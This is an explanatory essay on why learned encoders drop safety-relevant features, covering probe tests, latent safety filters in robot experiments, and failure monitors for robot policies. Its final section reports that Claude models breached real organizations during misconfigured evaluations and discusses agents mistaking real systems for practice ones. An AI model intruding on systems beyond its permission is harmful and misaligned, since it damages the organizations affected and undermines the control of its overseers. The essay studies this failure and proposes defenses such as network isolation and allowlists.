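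Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe what follows when an encoder gives two states the same latent. If the states also produce the same observation, every encoder will give them the same latent, so only another sensor or another source of information can help. If their observations differ, a second encoder that reads the original image can recover the difference. But anything that reads only the first encoder's latent, including a policy, an error detector or an uncertainty estimator, must treat the two states alike.

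An engineer can find out which loss has occurred by training two probes. A probe is a model that tries to predict one specific feature, such as whether an ambulance is present. One probe receives the raw images and the other receives the latents:

| Probe on raw input | Probe on latent | Likely cause | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Sensor loss | Another sensor or a human helper |
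| Succeeds | Fails | Encoder loss | A retrained or second encoder |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The policy makes poor use of the feature | Retraining the policy |

If the latent also summarizes earlier images, the first probe needs those images too. Otherwise the comparison is unfair.

The test needs examples of the feature, which must come from real recordings if the simulator has none. Someone must also suspect that the encoder drops that feature, unless the probes predict the oracle's error labels instead. In that case, a large gap between the two probes' performance shows that the encoder dropped something important, but not what it was.

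A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the probe may have learned poorly. For example, Mootz and colleagues gave a small classifier the complete state from their simulator, and it still rejected more safe actions than a classifier using a well-trained encoder. A successful probe can also mislead. If most of the recorded ambulances were near a hospital, the probe may have learned to recognize the hospital instead. Using pairs of scenes that differ only in the feature being probed avoids this problem.

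### A block that the camera recorded and the encoder dropped

Mootz and colleagues built such pairs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The network receives two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. A block stands somewhere in the maze, and only the images show where. Each planned action consists of five pushes. A safety filter checks the action and brakes the ball instead if the danger score is too high. An action counts as a hazard if the ball hits the block or a wall during the pushes or the braking that follows.

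In each of 600 pairs of scenes, the ball, the goal and the planned action are the same. Only the position of the block differs, so the action is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The researchers compared three encoders. The first belongs to a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next, trained without safety labels. The second comes from the same kind of model, also trained to predict safety labels. The third is a separate, smaller encoder that learned only from safety labels.

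The first encoder gave the two scenes of a pair almost identical latents. Its filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, accepting the action in 116 pairs and refusing it in 484. The filter for the separate encoder got both scenes right in 86 percent of the pairs. The separate encoder received the same images, so the camera had captured the block and the first encoder had failed to preserve it in the latents.

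To measure how much unnecessary caution such a loss causes, the researchers grouped similar latents and actions into cells. They define the overlap as

overlap = safe cases in cells that also contain a hazard / all safe cases.

Suppose one cell contains 40 safe cases and no hazards, another 50 safe cases and one hazard, and a third 10 safe cases and 20 hazards. The overlap is 60 percent, because 60 of the 100 safe cases share a cell with a hazard. To avoid every recorded hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse those 60 safe cases. A single hazard accounts for 50 of them, so the measure depends on the amount of data and the size of the cells.

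The filters the researchers ran can make different decisions within a cell. To compare them at the same level of risk, the researchers set each filter's threshold at the 11th lowest danger score among 598 hazards held out of training. This procedure, called conformal calibration, gives a new hazard from the same source at most a 2 percent chance of getting through.

| Encoder | Overlap | Pairs separated | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted |
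|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model, no safety labels | 96–97% | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 10% | 32% | 12% |
| Separate, safety labels only | 44–46% | 86% | 16% | 3% |

Each filter accepted about 2 percent of all hazards, as intended, but the first accepted 15 percent of those that the block caused. The limit applies to the average over all hazards, so the error rate for one kind can be much higher. If ambulances made up 1 percent of a car's hazards, a filter could miss every ambulance and still meet a 2 percent limit.

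Adding safety labels to the world model's training made little difference, so an incentive to keep a feature doesn't guarantee that the encoder will keep it. The separate encoder also helped the planner. With its filter, the ball reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, the same as with no filter, while runs ending in a collision with the block fell from 11 to 1 percent. With the first encoder's filter, the ball reached only 39 percent of the goals. The comparison isn't perfect, because the separate encoder used a different classifier in this test and its filter allowed more collisions with walls than the other two.

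The separate encoder could learn about the block because the training data contained blocks and labels for collisions with them. If the data contained no ambulances, nothing in training would lead the same kind of encoder to represent their lights.

### The extension proposed in 2020

Ramakrishnan and colleagues outlined how their approach might work with images and other complex observations:

1. Group similar states, or learn features that capture what matters for the task regardless of visual appearance.
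2. Pool the oracle's labels within each group and combine them as before.
3. Train a deep neural network to predict blind spots, creating varied new examples if there are too few.
4. Estimate a transition model in a space with fewer dimensions, so that the agent can still carry error labels forward to states it hasn't visited.

They proposed this as future work and didn't test it. Its success depends mainly on the first step. Suppose a car has recorded 1,000 images of large white vehicles, five of them ambulances, and the oracle has labeled them all. If the grouping uses an encoder that merges ambulances with vans, all 1,000 images end up in one group with five error labels. The map can correctly flag this group, but the car then has to ask for help with every large white vehicle. A deeper network in the third step can't fix this, because its input doesn't distinguish ambulances from vans.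 If the encoder keeps the flashing lights, the five ambulances can form their own group, and the car needs help with only those.

Grouping the raw images wouldn't solve the problem either. The lights might cover 20 of an image's 4,096 pixels, while moving the vehicle slightly to one side changes hundreds, so a standard clustering method would probably sort the images by position and weather. Features that ignore visual appearance could also miss the lights, which are part of the vehicle's appearance.

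Smaller groups reduce accidental merging but contain fewer labels. Mootz and colleagues sorted 96,000 training cases into 100 groups of latents and nine groups of actions, which gives about 107 cases per cell. With only 1,000 labels, an agent would have about one per cell, so grouping would no longer help. When they doubled the number of latent groups, the overlap for the first encoder fell only to about 85 percent. Even very small groups are unlikely to separate two scenes whose latents are almost identical.

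The maze experiment suggests that training an encoder directly on the oracle's labels is more promising. But about 17 percent of the recorded actions in the maze were hazards, so the encoder had thousands of them to learn from. Five images of ambulances would provide far fewer examples, and most variations on those images would still show the same vehicles.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

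Many recent failure detectors monitor vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), distinguishes monitors that read a policy's internal features from those that watch the robot from outside. Internal features can signal a failure before it is visible in the scene, but developers must refit such a monitor for each policy.

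*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to estimate at each step whether a run will fail, using features from the policy's last layer. The network learns from successful and failed runs, each labeled only as a whole. The researchers evaluated it by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well its scores separate failures from successes. Guessing scores 0.5. On simulated tasks that the detector hadn't trained on, the better of its two versions averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Measures based on the policy's own output probabilities reached only 0.54 to 0.62 on the policies that provide them, so the policy's confidence was a poor guide to failure. The researchers also collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a real robot arm, and *SAFE* again performed best.

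In the published examples from the real robot, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper. In two simulated examples, the arm missed its grasp but still made the placing movement. These examples come closest to a confident error, but the images could show that the gripper was empty. A car that drives steadily past a waiting ambulance shows no sign of trouble in its movement. *SAFE* could learn to recognize this mistake only if the last layer still distinguishes ambulances from vans and the training runs include such failures.

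In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the same detector in changed conditions, including clutter, new objects and different lighting. For one policy on a real robot, the detector's average F1 score was 0.41. Their improved version reached 0.54, but predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73 because most runs failed. The scores for both versions are averages over nine threshold settings, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. With a second policy, the improved version scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

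The improved version learns from extra runs with reworded instructions and distracting objects. In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues chose objects that would not change the task. Training on these runs helps a detector tolerate large changes that don't matter. A blind spot poses the opposite problem, in which a small change calls for a different action.

A detector can also learn from successes alone and flag anything unusual. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores for how unusual a situation is. Most depend on how far the current camera features and robot state are from those in successful demonstrations. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robots. These figures use the best-performing score for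 each test, which nobody would know in advance.

This method would probably miss the ambulance, because "large white vehicle" is common in successful runs. It can also react to changes that don't matter. Some scores flagged nearly every run, including successful ones, when the robot had to fold a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula or wipe up a spill with a green towel instead of a white or gray one. This happened unless the researchers had set the threshold in those conditions. Xu and colleagues also report that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

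*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) uses the policy's uncertainty to detect failures. The method was 79 percent accurate on nine simulated tasks that the policy hadn't trained on. The researchers chose these tasks because the policy succeeded at them 30 to 70 percent of the time. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the size of the actions and their consistency over time. Both signals may stay the same when a car drives past an ambulance, because the policy may be certain and its actions smooth.

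A learned representation doesn't come with a list of features, but Ahmed and colleagues partly restore one using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a layer's output as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is a feature, and because only a few are active at once, each can track a single quantity. The researchers name a feature after a concept from a fixed list, such as "gripper near the bowl", only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is active. They then check that the name still fits in runs they haven't used before.

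These features can show why a robot failed. For example, if a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the feature for closing is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, the policy decided to close too early. In a simulated test with one policy, a detector that used these features had an area under the ROC curve of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for one that used the original layer, and raised half as many false alarms. The test doesn't show how well the detector would work on a physical robot.

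An engineer could use the same method to look for a feature that is active when ambulances are present. If they find none, the encoder may have dropped the distinction, or the autoencoder may have failed to isolate it. The engineer would still have to think of ambulances first. The alarm can't use a feature that the policy doesn't represent.

A monitor outside the policy has the best chance of noticing the ambulance, because it doesn't share the policy's encoder. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one called Sentinel. It detects erratic behavior from changes in the policy's actions over time, and it uses a separate model that can interpret images and text to detect when the policy consistently takes actions that don't solve the task. This model may well recognize an ambulance in the video, but the task has to include giving way to ambulances. Otherwise,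 a car that keeps moving towards its destination counts as succeeding. Sentinel also detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them, which may be too late for a car.

### A pan of wax and a color camera

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a safety filter on a task that depends on temperature, which a color camera can barely show. A robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and must lift the pan before the wax exceeds 72°C. The robot has a color camera and an infrared camera, which measures heat. The researchers recorded 180 lifts and trained one world model on both kinds of image and another on color images alone.

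In each world model, the filter learns a value for every latent and action:

Q(z, a) = min{r, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}.

Here r is the current safety margin, which is negative once the wax is too hot, and z′ is the next latent. The value is the smallest margin the robot would encounter if it took action a and then acted as safely as possible. If the current margin is 0.8 but will fall to 0.4 even with the best later actions, the value is 0.4. The robot follows its original plan of leaving the pan on the hot plate as long as the value of that plan is above 0.3. Below that, the filter substitutes the action with the highest value.

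The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with only the color camera.

To measure how much the images reveal about safety, Kim and colleagues trained a probe on each encoder's output and used its predictions to estimate

information share = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing image X. The share of uncertainty removed is 0 if the image provides no information about this and 1 if it leaves no doubt. It was 0.22 for color, 0.80 for infrared and 0.85 for both. The color camera looked much closer to infrared when measured by accuracy, at 87 percent compared with 97 percent, because the wax was at a safe temperature in most of the images. The evaluation used only a tenth of 40 recorded runs.

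The probe worked from the encoder's output, so a low score could mean either that the color images lacked the information or that the encoder dropped it, as it did in the maze. A probe on the raw images would help settle this, but the next experiment also provides a clue.

### Using an extra sensor only during training

The researchers trained a third world model that receives only color images but must reconstruct both the color and the infrared images. This rewards the encoder for keeping any visible sign of heat. The information share was still low, at 0.15, probably because the color images contained little information about temperature. However, the maze experiment shows that an encoder can fail to keep a feature even when training rewards it.

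The extra training still changed the robot's behavior. Using only the color camera, the robot with the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The original color-only model seems to have learned the effect of lifting incorrectly. In one recorded run, it predicted that the wax would overheat even though the arm was lifting the pan away. The new model probably learned from the infrared images that lifting cools the wax, which helps even when the robot can't measure the temperature.

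But the robot still couldn't tell when to lift. The researchers measured the wax's brightness in the infrared image at the moment the filter intervened, on a scale where 0.75 marks the limit:

| Filter | Pan lifted | Brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Color only | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Color, with infrared in training | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Color and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

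The filter with both cameras usually intervened only when the wax was close to the limit. The filter that had infrared only during training intervened earlier on average, and at widely varying temperatures. It had learned a safe action but not when it was needed, like a car that pulls over for every large white vehicle.

### A bottle that may be full or empty

In a second task, a robot arm had to tilt an opaque bottle, which was either empty or full of rice, without spilling any. Color images showed rice on the plate but not whether there was rice in the bottle, so they could be used to detect a spill but not to predict one. Another world model also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

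Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials with a full bottle. In more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the color-only model had estimated the chance of a spill at under 20 percent. The model with touch made this mistake only once.

The researchers then used the 50 spills for conformal calibration, choosing thresholds that should let through about 12 percent of dangerous movements. The robot could pour only if the predicted chance of a spill was below 2 percent for the color-only model, or below 24 percent for the model with touch. They ran another 50 trials with each kind of bottle:

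| Model | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Color only | 14% | 18% |
| Color and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the two models equally safe with full bottles. But the color-only model could barely tell full bottles from empty ones, so it also stopped most pours from empty bottles. Calibration also required 50 real spills, which is acceptable with rice, but collecting 50 real failures to give way to an ambulance would not be acceptable. And if the calibration data contain no ambulances, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

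A filter can sometimes work even when a container's contents are hidden. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a robot had to avoid spilling candy from a bag, and its cameras couldn't show exactly where the candy was. When a person controlling the robot lifted the closed end of the bag too quickly, the filter overrode the movement. The bag's position was visible, and that was apparently a good enough clue.

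### Language-model agents and real systems

Language-model agents receive text, such as instructions, files and the output of programs. Developers often train and test them in synthetic environments, including practice computer systems. A task may require the agent to break into a practice system, which harms nobody. If training includes only practice systems, the reward never depends on whether a system is real, so the agent has no reason to learn the distinction, just as a simulated car has no reason to learn about ambulances.

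Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 that its Claude language models had breached real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Breaking into an organization without permission is unacceptable, so the models' observations meet the formal definition of a blind spot, however the models interpreted the systems. The breaches alone don't show why the models acted as they did.

If the text is the same for a practice system and a real one, the information that distinguishes them is lost at the sensor, and the agent cannot recover it by reasoning about the text. Instructions that wrongly describe a real system as a simulation would make this worse by giving the agent evidence for the wrong answer. If the text does contain clues, such as signs of real customers, the agent may have learned to ignore them. An agent might also represent the system as real and attack it anyway, in which case its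 representation would be adequate and the fault would lie in the goals or rules it had learned.

Researchers could study this with pairs of transcripts that differ only in the evidence that a system is real. They could train one probe on the text and another on the model's internal activity, then check whether the model's actions change. The pairs would need careful design because a probe could learn to recognize other differences, for example if practice systems tend to have tidy file names.

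Making practice systems more realistic usually makes training more useful, but it also removes the clues that distinguish practice from reality. An agent that trains only on very realistic exercises could mistake a real system for another exercise. Training could instead include systems that the agent must leave alone, along with a reliable way to check what it has permission to access.

Developers can also limit the damage by cutting the practice environment off from outside networks, or by having a separate program block any connection to a system that isn't on an approved list. These barriers work even if the agent can't tell a real system from a practice one. They have to be configured correctly, however, so someone has to test them before the agent starts.
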